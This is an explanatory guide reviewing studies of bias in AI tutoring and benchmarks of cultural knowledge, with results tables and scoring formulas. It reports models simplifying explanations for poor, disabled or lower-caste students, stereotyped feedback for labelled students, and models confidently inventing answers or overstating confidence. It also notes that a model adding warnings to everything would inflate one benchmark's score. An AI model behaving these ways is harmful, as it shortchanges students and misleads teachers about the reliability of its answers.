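Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, extended this design to college students of science and mathematics in India and the United States. Each Indian profile combined caste, income, language of schooling, school board, college tier, location, gender and disability. The American profiles replaced caste, language of schooling and school board with race and school type. They sampled 100 profiles per country from about 5,000 possible combinations and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS. The models chose among explanations at five difficulty levels and wrote their own explanations for two sets of problems, one from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges.

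The researchers made 925 comparisons, and 146 were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They measured the size of each gap with Cohen's d:

d = the difference between two groups' averages ÷ the typical spread of individual explanations

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These results are for written explanations of the entrance-exam problems:

| Students compared | Model and profiles | Average grade levels | d |
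|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income | Qwen 2.5, American | 12.86 and 11.28 | 0.69 |
| High and low income | GPT-4o-mini, Indian | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.21 |
| Able-bodied and disabled | GPT-4o-mini, American | 11.57 and 10.70 | 0.43 |
| Schooled in English and in Hindi or a regional language | Qwen 2.5, Indian | 12.12 and 11.49 | 0.26 |
| Ivy League and community college | GPT-4o-mini, American | 11.19 and 10.72 | 0.23 |

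Income was the most widespread factor, accounting for 34 of the 146 significant gaps and affecting all four models, with values of d from 0.21 to 0.81. For GPT-OSS, though, the income gap was significant only for Indian profiles on one set of problems. GPT-OSS also reversed the disability gap by writing slightly more complex text for disabled students.

School type made no significant difference. The full results include a few effects of caste and race, although Gupta and colleagues describe these as absent. GPT-4o wrote its most complex mathematics explanations for students from the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes, the opposite of what a caste stereotype would predict. Qwen's explanations differed by race. Language of schooling has values of d well below the largest ones for income, even though the researchers call it the largest single effect.

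The results are less certain than the statistics suggest, because the tests treat thousands of explanations as independent when they come from only 100 profiles per country. The American set is also skewed, since 83 of its 100 profiles are rural and 66 are from the Ivy League. The profiles differ in many ways at once, so a gap between rich and poor students could partly come from their other differences. The income result is still believable because it also appeared when the researchers changed one attribute at a time.

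Reading level is a crude measure of a mathematics explanation. Readability formulas placed some explanations at grade 1 and others above grade 30, probably because equations and lists distort the scores. Qwen's two explanations of a problem about a lamp and a capacitor show both the harm of teaching students differently and the limits of measuring it by reading level. A high-income man at an elite college got text at grade 18.7 that reached the final steps of the solution. A poor, disabled, rural student from a Scheduled Tribe, one of India's officially recognized Indigenous groups, got text at grade 8.4. It explained basic terms at such length that it hit the length limit. Both explanations wrongly subtracted 100 volts from 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor, which is actually about 173 volts.

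### When disadvantages combine

Gupta and colleagues argue that disadvantages compound, so that a student with two of them loses more than the sum of the separate losses. These are the average grade levels of GPT-4o-mini's explanations for Indian students:

| | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 11.33 | 10.70 |
| Low income | 10.65 | 9.87 |

Compared with a high-income student who isn't disabled, low income alone lowers the level of an explanation by 0.68 grades and disability alone by 0.63. Together they lower it by 1.46 grades, 0.15 more than the sum of 1.31. That difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 0.34 even if every explanation counts as independent. Low income and a less prestigious college together lower the level by 1.15 grades, slightly less than the sum of 1.30.

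These disadvantages mostly add up without making each other worse. The measured gap between the most privileged and the most marginalized profiles was 2.55 grades, and several moderate losses can add up to a gap of that size. A paired test that changes only one fact can't measure the total, so an auditor should also compare a few realistic combinations.

### Word associations in tutor training lessons

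Some bias tests look for stereotypes in a finished text instead of comparing replies to students. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, applied one to AI-written lessons for training tutors. CEAT stands for Contextualized Embedding Association Test. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word in its sentence, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. The test takes words for two groups and words for two sets of traits, and calculates for each group word:

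association = average similarity to the first traits − average similarity to the second traits

It then subtracts one group's average association from the other's and divides the difference by the spread across all the group words. Finally, it combines the results from many contexts. A score near zero means neither group is closer to either set of traits.

Normally a person has to pick the words, but Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them and compared the results with lists made by three people. In a lesson profiling successful students, both methods linked the American student with independence and creativity and the Chinese student with discipline and precision.

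Across four texts, scores from lists made by people and lists made by GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.993. This is encouraging, but four texts are very few, and the correlation shows only that GPT-4o can replace people in making the lists, not that the scores measure harm. Three of the four texts had scores with an absolute value below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

CEAT could help a publisher with hundreds of lessons find the ones where, say, Chinese characters are always disciplined and American ones always creative. It can't detect a missing group, a false statement about a festival or a difference in how a tutor treats two students. It may flag a lesson that quotes a stereotype to criticize it, since the same words appear together.

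### Adaptation or stereotyping?

Weissburg and colleagues do not settle when accommodation becomes stereotyping. A workable rule is that a change counts as accommodation if it responds to something the student asked for or showed in their work, and the student can still learn the same thing.

Suppose a student in Kerala asks for a local example of exchange rates. A problem about an uncle who sends money home from Dubai would suit many families there, and the arithmetic can be as hard as in any other problem. But if a tutor gives this example, unasked, to every student from Kerala, it is guessing about their families. GPT-4o's example with apples was worse because it also removed the currencies from a lesson on exchange rates.

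A profile that mentions caste is harder to handle because caste is sometimes relevant. India reserves places at public engineering colleges for certain categories, so a student who asks about admission needs an answer that takes caste into account, but the same student's question about a capacitor has nothing to do with caste. The safest approach is to leave caste out of requests where it isn't relevant, rather than trust the model to ignore it.

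When students in the essay test were labeled English learners, the models corrected more grammar and asked fewer questions about the argument. This is different from using simpler English, which can suit a newcomer. A teacher can ask for reasons in very simple English: "Why do you think so? Show me the line in the article." The label "English learner" is some evidence of what a student needs, although it covers both beginners and nearly fluent students. Tan and colleagues found similar language corrections for students labeled "Hispanic," even though that label is no evidence of what a student needs.

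Gupta and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels and letting students choose. This avoids guessing a student's level from a profile. But students who are used to low expectations may pick the easiest version, so a teacher should check what they choose.

### Are stated profiles too artificial?

One Indian profile reads "General from IIT from Metro area English-medium educated CBSE board Male low-income," which is not how real students introduce themselves. The requests also encourage the model to guess. Weissburg and colleagues told it to choose an explanation "based on your estimation of their abilities," but the label was the only information it had about the student. A model could hardly follow that instruction without using the label, so the result may not apply well to a tutor that has seen a month of the student's work.

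The best evidence on this objection comes from the essay test, which Tan and colleagues also ran with names like Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of labels. Some of the same shifts appeared, but they were smaller, noisier and less consistent. The measured effects of stated labels are also somewhat inflated. The researchers picked the 20 words that best distinguished the comments for each label, then measured how much more common those words were in the same comments, which guaranteed some increase.

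Feedback can be biased even when no label states the student's background. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports that gender cues in students' own texts also changed the feedback. Comments on texts with female cues were more personal, emotional and directive. Some labels are also realistic, since schools record who is an English learner or has a learning disability, and a teacher might well type that into a feedback tool.

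Gupta and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because real products may personalize even more. The test with names suggests that the results instead overstate the differences for race and gender, at least when a tool sees only a name and an essay. A school that wants to check its own tool should therefore test it with names and real student writing. If the comments to Hannah were more demanding in 60 percent of pairs, the school would need about 200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

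## Choosing and reading a test of cultural knowledge

A publisher in Jakarta who needs reading passages may have a dozen models to choose from, and local readers would take months to mark stories from each one. Published benchmark scores are a faster way to shorten the list, but they are easy to misread because tests of cultural knowledge can rank the same models differently.

### Four questions to ask

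To interpret a score, a publisher needs to know where the questions came from, which groups they cover, how the models gave their answers and how the researchers scored them.

Many multilingual scores come from translations of MMLU, a large English test of academic subjects. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28 percent of MMLU's questions depend on cultural knowledge, and that translation doesn't remove their Western bias. The project's benchmark, Global-MMLU, separates these questions from the rest, which helps readers see how much a score depends on cultural knowledge. Models rank differently on the two sets. But a good score on the culture-dependent questions in Indonesian is still weak evidence that a model knows about Indonesia, because the translated questions can still be about subjects like American law.

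Other benchmarks start from local material. INCLUDE uses questions from local examinations, BLEnD covers everyday life, and MultiLoKo tests local facts. A publisher of exam workbooks would learn most from INCLUDE, but exams leave out much of home life, so BLEnD is a better match for family stories. People wrote CulturalBench's questions to defeat models, so it is good at exposing weaknesses but a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

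The groups in a benchmark may not match the children who will read the material. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) groups its questions by language, so its Portuguese score combines questions about Portugal and Brazil. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate score for each pairing of language and country. Models averaged 46 percent on its Chinese riddles from Singapore and 29 percent on those from mainland China, although both sets use the same script. Different people wrote the two sets, so the mainland riddles may simply be harder.

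The answer format changes what a score means. With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about 25 percent right by guessing. A score of 62 percent therefore suggests that it knew only about half the answers:

share known = (62 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.49

Short-answer tests are closer to lesson writing than multiple-choice tests are, because the model has no options to choose from, but they are harder to score. Nguyen and colleagues found that a program looking for exact matches missed about 47 percent of the answers that were eventually counted as correct. When they included the missed answers, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from fifth place to third. Language models used as judges can recognize alternative answers, but in the same study each judge rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the reference answer.

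The table compares eight tests. TriviaRoomQA is the quiz used in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. The scores are for the best model in each of three 2026 studies. Those studies didn't rerun the five older tests.

| Test | Source of questions | Size | Coverage | Answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | Translated academic test | 15,908 per language | 42 languages | Multiple choice | |
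| INCLUDE | Local examinations | About 197,000 | 44 languages | Multiple choice | |
| BLEnD | Everyday life | About 52,600 | 13 languages, 16 places | Both | |
| CulturalBench | People trying to defeat models | 1,227 | 45 regions, in English | Multiple choice | |
| MultiLoKo | Local facts | 15,500 | 31 languages | Listed as multiple choice | |
| MSQA | Local-language sources | 1,064 | 11 languages | Short answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.7 |
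| CulturalRiddles | Original riddles | 6,191 | 51 languages, 45 countries | Short answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.4% |
| TriviaRoomQA | Quiz website | 3,300 in each language, plus 5,340 in French | 6 European languages | Multiple choice | An open model, 72% |

Published comparisons of benchmarks can contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues give the size of BLEnD as "52 countries," apparently a garbled count of its questions. They also list MultiLoKo as multiple choice, so it is worth checking its questions before relying on that description.

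### MSQA: local facts in eleven languages

Native speakers wrote the questions in MSQA from facts they found in local encyclopedias, laws, dictionaries, forums and folklore sites. Each question has one short answer that won't change over time. One Malay question is how many times people strike a gong at the end of a funeral among the Murut Kolor, and whether the number differs for men and women. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

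Chen and colleagues published results for 21 models in July 2026. Each model answered every question five times, in the question's own language. These are seven of the results, in percent, with the overall score, F, in the last column:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
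| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 49.7 | 2.8 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 |

A model's rank on other tests of facts was a poor predictor of its rank on MSQA. Among the models evaluated on all three tests, Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked second on both an English and a Chinese test but eighth on MSQA. GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on one of those two tests and third on MSQA.

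The most common error, accounting for 47 percent of wrong answers, was naming a similar but incorrect custom, belief, dish or symbol. Such errors are hard for an outsider to notice because the wrong answer resembles the correct one.

### How declining to answer changes the score

F combines the percentage of all questions that a model answered correctly with the percentage of its definite answers that were correct.

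F = 2 × correct overall × correct when answering ÷ (correct overall + correct when answering)

Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5 percent of all questions right and 21.7 percent wrong, so it gave a definite answer to 61.2 percent. When it answered, it was right 39.5 ÷ 61.2 = 64.5 percent of the time. Its score is therefore

F = 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 ÷ (39.5 + 64.5) = 5,095.5 ÷ 104 = 49.0

Declining helps a model's F less than one might expect. The formula simplifies to

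F = 200 × correct overall ÷ (100 + percentage answered)

A wrong answer lowers F slightly because it raises the percentage answered, but a right answer raises F much more, so a guess improves the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F. For Claude Opus 4.7, this threshold is 24.5 percent. The model would have scored higher by guessing on the questions it declined, even if nearly three-quarters of those guesses had been wrong.

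This is a strange standard for teaching material. If a model declines to say how a funeral ends, the writer can ask someone, but a confident wrong answer may go straight into the book. If each wrong answer canceled out a correct one, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still lead with 38.3 points (67.9 − 29.6), but Claude Opus 4.7 would move from seventh place to second with 17.8, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 11.9. A publisher should look at the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers and decide how much a wrong one matters.

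Declining to answer probably also explains why Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower than the older Opus 4.6 in Chinese (11.3 against 43.9) and Thai (16.9 against 51.0). The newer model did better in French, Indonesian, Korean and Portuguese. Chen and colleagues treat the low scores as gaps in cultural coverage. But the new version seems unlikely to have lost most of its knowledge of China while improving on Korea, so it may have declined far more of the Chinese and Thai questions.

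### How far to trust the MSQA ranking

MSQA has no questions in Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa, such as Swahili. A publisher in Nairobi or Hyderabad can't infer much from a model's average score over eleven other languages.

Even for the languages MSQA covers, its scores are imprecise. Nine of them have only 80 to 95 questions each, so a model that gets half right has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Running the questions five times doesn't solve this, because the sample of facts stays the same. The Thai and Portuguese questions are also generally easier than the Japanese ones, so a higher score in Thai doesn't show that a model has more knowledge of Thailand than of Japan. Comparing two models in the same language is safer.

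How the researchers selected questions may have affected the ranking. They tried each question on GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Doubao. If the models answered a question correctly in more than three runs, reviewers rechecked it and could revise it, replace it or change its difficulty label. This would tend to remove questions that GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao models can answer, while keeping those that only Gemini or Claude models can answer. Some of Gemini's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 may come from this filter. On CulturalRiddles, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 is only about 3 points, though the two tests differ in many ways.

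Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged every answer, including its own, against the reference. That is an obvious conflict, but probably not a large source of error. In a check of 600 answers, people agreed with its judgments 98 percent of the time, and about as often for Gemini's own answers as for those of GPT and Claude. The check left out English and Chinese, which make up 28 percent of the questions.

A judge can also only be as accurate as the reference answers it checks against. One example question in the paper is about the year Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal. The paper gives 1916 as the reference answer, but the correct year is 1815. This may be a misprint in the paper, but if the test has the same mistake, models lose points for correct answers. Another question is which Portuguese expression means a quiet person. The reference answer is the equivalent of "the cat got your tongue,"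 but a native speaker could probably think of other expressions that fit.

Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, and five of the 21 models are ByteDance's Doubao and Seed models. There is little sign of favoritism, since the best of the five came sixth and the filtering probably hurt Doubao. The ByteDance connection is still a reason to look for the same result in a test by someone else, especially because the choice of score can move a competitor from seventh to second.

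### Confidence and web search on MSQA

A teacher might try to catch errors by asking the model how sure it is. Chen and colleagues tested this by having models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They grouped the answers by confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, if a model is 95 percent confident in each of ten answers and gets four right, the gap is 55 points.

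Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence. GPT-5.2 had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 34.1 points, while Qwen3-Next's was 68.2. Even GPT-5.2's gap makes its confidence nearly useless for deciding which facts to check, though the researchers call its result reasonable.

Asking the same question again is more informative. When the researchers collected up to 32 answers to each question, models often answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. A teacher who gets three different answers in three new conversations has good reason to look the fact up, but matching answers can also be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

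Web search helped only a little. When each model had access to the same search results, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5 percent. The comparison leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, because the researchers couldn't connect it to their search system. They suggest that search engines often have trouble finding local sources, and that models sometimes fail to use the relevant pages they have.

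The confidence and search results are hard to compare with the main ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 got 39.0 percent right in the main test, about twice its score in the search test. Gemini's average confidence gap was 39.1 points, but with the 67.9 percent it got right in the main test, the gap would have been only 32.1 points even if it had been fully confident in every answer. Both side tests may have used harder questions or different settings, so they are better evidence that the problems exist than of how large they are.

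### Riddles from 62 communities

MSQA tests single facts. In CulturalRiddles, a model first has to work out what a clue means. One German riddle is "Name of the German 9/11." Germans write the day before the month, so the date is November 9, when Nazis attacked Jewish homes and businesses in 1938 and the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, "day of fate." Some models answered with the September 11, 2001, attacks on the United States.

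Nguyen and colleagues recruited 167 volunteers, who wrote roughly 100 riddles for each of 62 communities. A community here means the speakers of one language in one country, such as Konkani speakers in India. The topics include politics, sports, everyday life and two that each community chose, such as the etiquette of public baths in Japan. The researchers then tested 28 configurations, each a model with particular settings.

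The scoring is the strongest part of the study. A program accepted exact matches, and native speakers judged the most common of the other answers without knowing which model had written them. Their judgments covered 59 percent of all responses. Two language models scored most of the rest, and an answer counted only if both gave it the same score. The main results include only the 57 communities where at least one native speaker had provided valid judgments.

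Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.4 percent, GPT-5.5 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 66.0 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best open model at 63.8 percent. The model judges may have favored the top two slightly, since among answers that people had rejected, they jointly accepted 9.0 percent of Gemini's and 6.9 percent of GPT-5.5's. But they scored only a minority of the responses, so this can't have changed the totals much.

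Models were told to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know, but no configuration admitted ignorance in more than 3.8 percent of cases. About 24 percent of the responses that people or rules scored were invented or irrelevant. Given these results, the 38.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers that MSQA counted as declining looks less like a fixed trait of the model. MSQA also used different instructions and counts vague and incomplete answers as declining. A publisher who wants a model to admit ignorance should test it with the publisher's own instructions.

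### When web search made answers worse

GPT-5.5's accuracy on the riddles fell by 11.8 points with web search. Native speakers classified many of the wrong answers it gave with search to riddles it had answered correctly without it. In 39 percent of these answers, the model named the right kind of thing but the wrong one, and in 25 percent it made something up.

The researchers suspect that search strengthens the most familiar association with a keyword. A Swahili riddle from Kenya asks for the home of the Lunatic Express, a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. Search results for the nickname would mostly be about the railway, so they could lead a model to overlook the word "home."

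This result comes from one run of one model, on riddles that writers were told to make hard to solve with a single search. It isn't a reason for a teacher to turn off search when checking the date of a festival. Search helped two of the three models named in the MSQA results and two small models in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. It seems most useful when the request already contains the right words to look up, which a request for a story often doesn't.

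### Do regional models do better at home?

The riddles gave no evidence that regional models have an advantage in the regions they are meant for. Nguyen and colleagues compared regional versions of Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models, and found no significant differences within any region. SEA-LION, a Qwen model adapted for Southeast Asia, scored 5.5 points higher overall than the original, but its gain in Southeast Asia wasn't significantly larger than its gain elsewhere.

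The Tiny Aya comparison is a weak test, because no model with 8 billion parameters or fewer got more than 10.4 percent of the riddles right. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training.) When every version scores this low, it is hard to detect whether one does better on riddles from its own region. The SEA-LION result is more informative. It suggests that a publisher in Jakarta might benefit from the model, though not in a way specific to Indonesia.

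Other evidence is more favorable to regional models. On the 84 French questions in MSQA, a small French-oriented model got 11 right, a general model of the same size got 3, and a somewhat larger general European model got 16. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (Ohashi and Iyatomi, 2026) also found that a Japanese model did well on Japanese commonsense questions. A regional model is worth including in a comparison, but its label isn't a reason to choose it over a stronger general model.

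### Songs, films and celebrities

School materials refer to popular culture as well as customs and history. A reading passage may mention a singer, and a probability problem may involve a television contest. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* tested 30 open models' knowledge of popular culture with questions from a French quiz website.

The models did best on history and geography and worst on music, films, people and news. On these last four subjects, 18 of the 30 models scored below 50 percent, where guessing would give 25. Every model correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four identified what was on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*, a detail many teenagers know.

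Difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for models. Five French speakers answered questions on the models' easiest and hardest topics. On the hardest topics, the speakers did well on the beginner questions and gradually worse on the advanced ones, while the models scored close to chance at every level. A teacher therefore can't assume that a model that can answer obscure questions about a medieval king can also answer basic ones about a local television show.

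Five people are too few to estimate how well French speakers do in general. The study also left out the leading commercial models, and its largest model has 70 billion parameters, so a leading chatbot would probably score higher. The pattern is still worth checking for, since companies train large and small models on much of the same kind of text.

### When a high average is misleading

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 79.4 percent on the riddles, but its results varied widely between communities. In the eight hardest communities, which include speakers of Swahili in Kenya, Yoruba in Nigeria and Buginese in Indonesia, it averaged 43 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 39 percent. The publisher in Jakarta might reasonably use Gemini for stories in Indonesian but still need far more local checking for stories about Buginese families.

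The amount of text available in a language explains part of this. Across all the models, accuracy was 37 percent for languages with the most web pages and 13 percent for those with the fewest. But Swahili has a moderate number of pages and was still among the hardest languages, so a publisher can't reliably estimate a model's score for one community from the amount of text in its language.

An average can also be high because many of the questions have little to do with the culture. Ohashi and Iyatomi developed a score to detect this:

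cultural specificity = how common something is in Japan − how common it is, on average, in the other countries

A language model estimates how common something is in each country, from 0 to 1. Something common in Japan and rare elsewhere gets a score near 1 for being specific to one country. Taking milk out of the refrigerator is common in many countries, so it should score near 0.

They applied the score to two tests of Japanese common sense. In the first, 52 percent of the questions scored 0.1 or less. The second test is about whether actions are morally acceptable, and 81 percent of its questions scored 0.1 or less. Llama 3.1 answered 81 percent of the second test correctly, but its accuracy fell from 84 percent on the least specific questions to 66 percent on a group of 102 highly specific ones. The accuracy of the Japanese model llm-jp fell only from 92 to 89 percent between the same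 groups.

These are small, older models, and a language model's estimate of what is common in nineteen countries may itself contain cultural errors. The method is still useful for sorting a long test before local people check it. Someone with less time can read twenty questions from a benchmark and count how many a person from another country could answer.

### What a low score on a hard test means

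No model got more than 22 percent on the riddles in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. For each community, one person wrote all the riddles and one person judged the answers. The low scores are good evidence that models know little of what those two writers had in mind, but weaker evidence of how little they know about the communities as a whole, because a different writer might have chosen easier clues or better-known subjects.

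It would help to know how many other Mongondow speakers could solve the riddles. A second native speaker checked that each one was solvable, but could see the answer. The researchers didn't require that everyone in a community could solve every riddle, since some depend on knowledge from one region or generation. If most speakers would get only a third right, a score of 22 percent would be much less alarming.

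Writers may also have made the riddles harder specifically for models. Of the 76 writers who answered a survey, 46 percent had tried riddles on AI tools to judge their difficulty. MSQA's hardest questions go well beyond what a school story normally needs. To answer one of them, a model must know where and on what date the first congress of Tver *zemstvo* doctors opened in Russia (the *zemstvo* was a form of local government). Eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones. A score of 50 percent on MSQA therefore doesn't mean that half the cultural details in a model's lessons will be wrong.

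It isn't an upper limit on the errors either, because a model can know a fact and still get it wrong in a story, as the quiz based on the marked Indian stories showed. Hard questions are most useful for telling strong models apart, which may all score above 90 percent on an easier test.

The leading models on both main rankings date from the first half of 2026, and companies have since released better ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested several newer models, but only on crosswords made from the riddles. GPT-6 Astra placed 88.3 percent of the answers correctly. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75.6 percent right when it listed its answers, but only 5.4 percent when it had to write them into the grid. Crosswords give the length of each answer and some of its letters, and the researchers left out several languages, including Chinese and Thai. These scores therefore don't measure how much the newer models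 have improved on the original riddles.

A publisher who has narrowed the list to two or three current models can create a small test for the material it plans to produce. About 80 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a model that gets 60 percent right and one that gets 80. Local people should write the questions in the local language, include plenty of easy ones, and keep those that a model answers correctly. A few other people from the community should then take the test without seeing the answers. If they disagree about an answer, the question needs rewriting before it is used to score a model.

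## Testing whether a model uses cultural knowledge in realistic tasks

A quiz question about a custom makes it obvious that the custom matters. A teacher's request usually doesn't, because the teacher is thinking about timings and worksheets, or has never heard of the custom. For example, observant Ethiopian Orthodox Christians eat no meat, eggs or dairy on most Wednesdays and Fridays. A tester could use this fact in three ways:

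| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quiz question | Which foods do observant Ethiopian Orthodox Christians avoid on most Fridays? |
| Judgement | A teacher in Addis Ababa serves cheese pizza to her Orthodox students on a Friday in November. Is this acceptable? |
| Planning request | Plan a pizza party for my class of thirty ten-year-olds in Addis Ababa on the first Friday in November. I need a shopping list, three games and a note to parents. |

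To answer the quiz question, a model only has to recall a fact. To make the judgement, it also has to apply the fact, but the word "acceptable" strongly hints that something may be wrong. The planning request has no such hint. The model has to connect "Friday" and "Addis Ababa" with a fast that the request doesn't mention, while also working out how much pizza thirty children need. A model could therefore get the quiz question and the judgement right and still include cheese in the plan. A good plan would leave out the cheese, move the party to a day without a fast or suggest asking which students are fasting.

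### Judging whether conduct is acceptable

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested judgements of this kind with about 2,600 short situations from 75 countries. Models had to decide whether what someone did was socially acceptable in that country. To vary how much help the models got, the researchers named only the country, added a general value, or stated the norm itself. For the pizza party, the value might be respect for religious practice, and the norm would be that Orthodox Christians avoid animal products on Fridays.

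An earlier version of the paper, *NormAd* (2024), has F1 scores for several models, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Country only | Country and value | Norm stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

None of these models scored above 0.47 when given only the country. Three of the four did best when given the norm, but they still made many mistakes. Giving them the general value did not reliably help. Llama 2 70B's score of 0.17 is so low that the model probably gave nearly the same answer to every situation.

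All four models are long out of date, so their scores don't indicate how current models would perform. The design is still useful because it separates recalling a norm from applying one. It can't show whether a model would notice the norm without being asked about it, since every question is about whether the conduct is acceptable.

### Noticing a problem in a harmless request

In Türkiye, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hides details like this in ordinary requests, where the user unknowingly plans to do something offensive or illegal as a small part of a larger task. For example, a user might ask for a clean-up schedule after a school picnic, with the leftover bread going into the trash.

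The researchers covered ten countries. For each, a model with web search proposed local sensitivities about food, gifts, mourning, forms of address, public behavior and law. Two native speakers ranked them, and the test used the top 20. Each sensitivity was the basis for five longer requests, for a total of 100 per country. The native speakers rejected requests that were unnatural or made the problem too easy to spot.

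A model judge, GPT-5.2, decided whether each reply showed awareness of the problem. Replies that had nothing to do with the request didn't count either way:

cultural sensitivity rate = relevant replies that recognize the problem ÷ all relevant replies

These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | United States | India | Türkiye | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 63 | 64 | 76.1 |
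| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87 | 58 | 54 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 63 | 52 | 64.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32 | 6 | 3 | 13.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | 4 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Average of ten models | 69.5 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

The models also answered 200 short requests about the same sensitivities, in which the offensive plan was the main subject. They recognized 83.2 percent of the problems in these but only 49.9 percent in the longer requests, where they had other work to do. Every model did worse on the longer requests. Missing knowledge can't explain most of the drop, because the sensitivities were the same. The Indian stories showed a similar gap between having knowledge and using it, but this test measures the gap more cleanly.

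The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of requests, since the native speakers kept only those with well-hidden problems. A typical request from a teacher may contain a more obvious clue, or no problem at all.

Every request in the test contains a problem, so a model that added a cultural warning to everything it wrote would score very well, even though teachers would soon stop reading its warnings. The score also depends on the reply showing that the model noticed the problem. If a model wrote a picnic plan in which the children took the bread home, but didn't explain why, the judge might give it no credit, although the plan would be fine for the class.

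The results for single countries are also less precise than 100 requests would suggest, because a model that knows about the bread may well notice it in all five requests. If all 100 requests were independent, the score of a model that notices half the problems would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the five requests about each sensitivity always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the margin would be about 22 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two. The difference between Mistral and Gemini is far too large to be luck, but Gemini's small lead over Claude in India isn't good evidence that Gemini does better there.

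Claude Opus 4.6 came second and also wrote the longer requests, which could have helped or hurt its ranking. The judge could have affected the ranking too, but probably less, since it agreed with native speakers on 87.6 percent of 350 replies.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 regional models, each in its own country. Most recognized fewer than 15 percent of the problems, and several recognized none. A publisher therefore shouldn't count on a local model to detect local problems. Many of these models are small, however, so the results don't show that regional training is useless.

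### Practical problems with one right answer

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 practical problems that require cultural knowledge, in 14 languages and covering 51 countries and regions. For example, to advise someone in China who wants to buy flowers at the end of August, a model has to work out which festival is coming, what people do for it and what different flowers mean. Each problem has a short scenario, a question and an answer brief enough for a model to check.

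Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5 percent. Without search, it scored 37.9 percent and GPT-5 scored 37.6 percent. Search made little difference to the Qwen models' scores. All these models were available in August 2025, so current ones may do much better.

The researchers selected for hard problems, so the low scores don't mean that models fail at most everyday tasks. When at least two of three older models could solve a draft problem, the researchers asked annotators to make it harder, for example by replacing a well-known place with an obscure one. They also removed every problem that all 15 tested configurations had solved.

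Some of the problems may also reflect a visitor's view of a country. As one source, the researchers searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, in Chinese for posts about other countries. The annotators for Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English were Chinese speakers who had studied those languages for eight to twenty years. They could write a sound question about visas or train tickets, but a Japanese parent might choose very different problems to represent daily life.

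Translating the problems into English lowered Gemini's score from 44.5 to 36.4 percent. The problems seldom name the country, so translation removed the clue that the original language gave. In *XL-SafetyBench*, English made models better at noticing problems from countries with non-European languages but worse at noticing those from countries with European languages. Neither study shows that one language is always better, but a teacher who writes in English for a class in Hanoi should at least name the city.

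Answering the questions in *CulturALL* is closer to a teacher's work than recalling a list of facts, because the model has to combine several pieces of information. It is still quite different from writing a lesson, because each question specifies what the model has to work out and the answer is only a few words.

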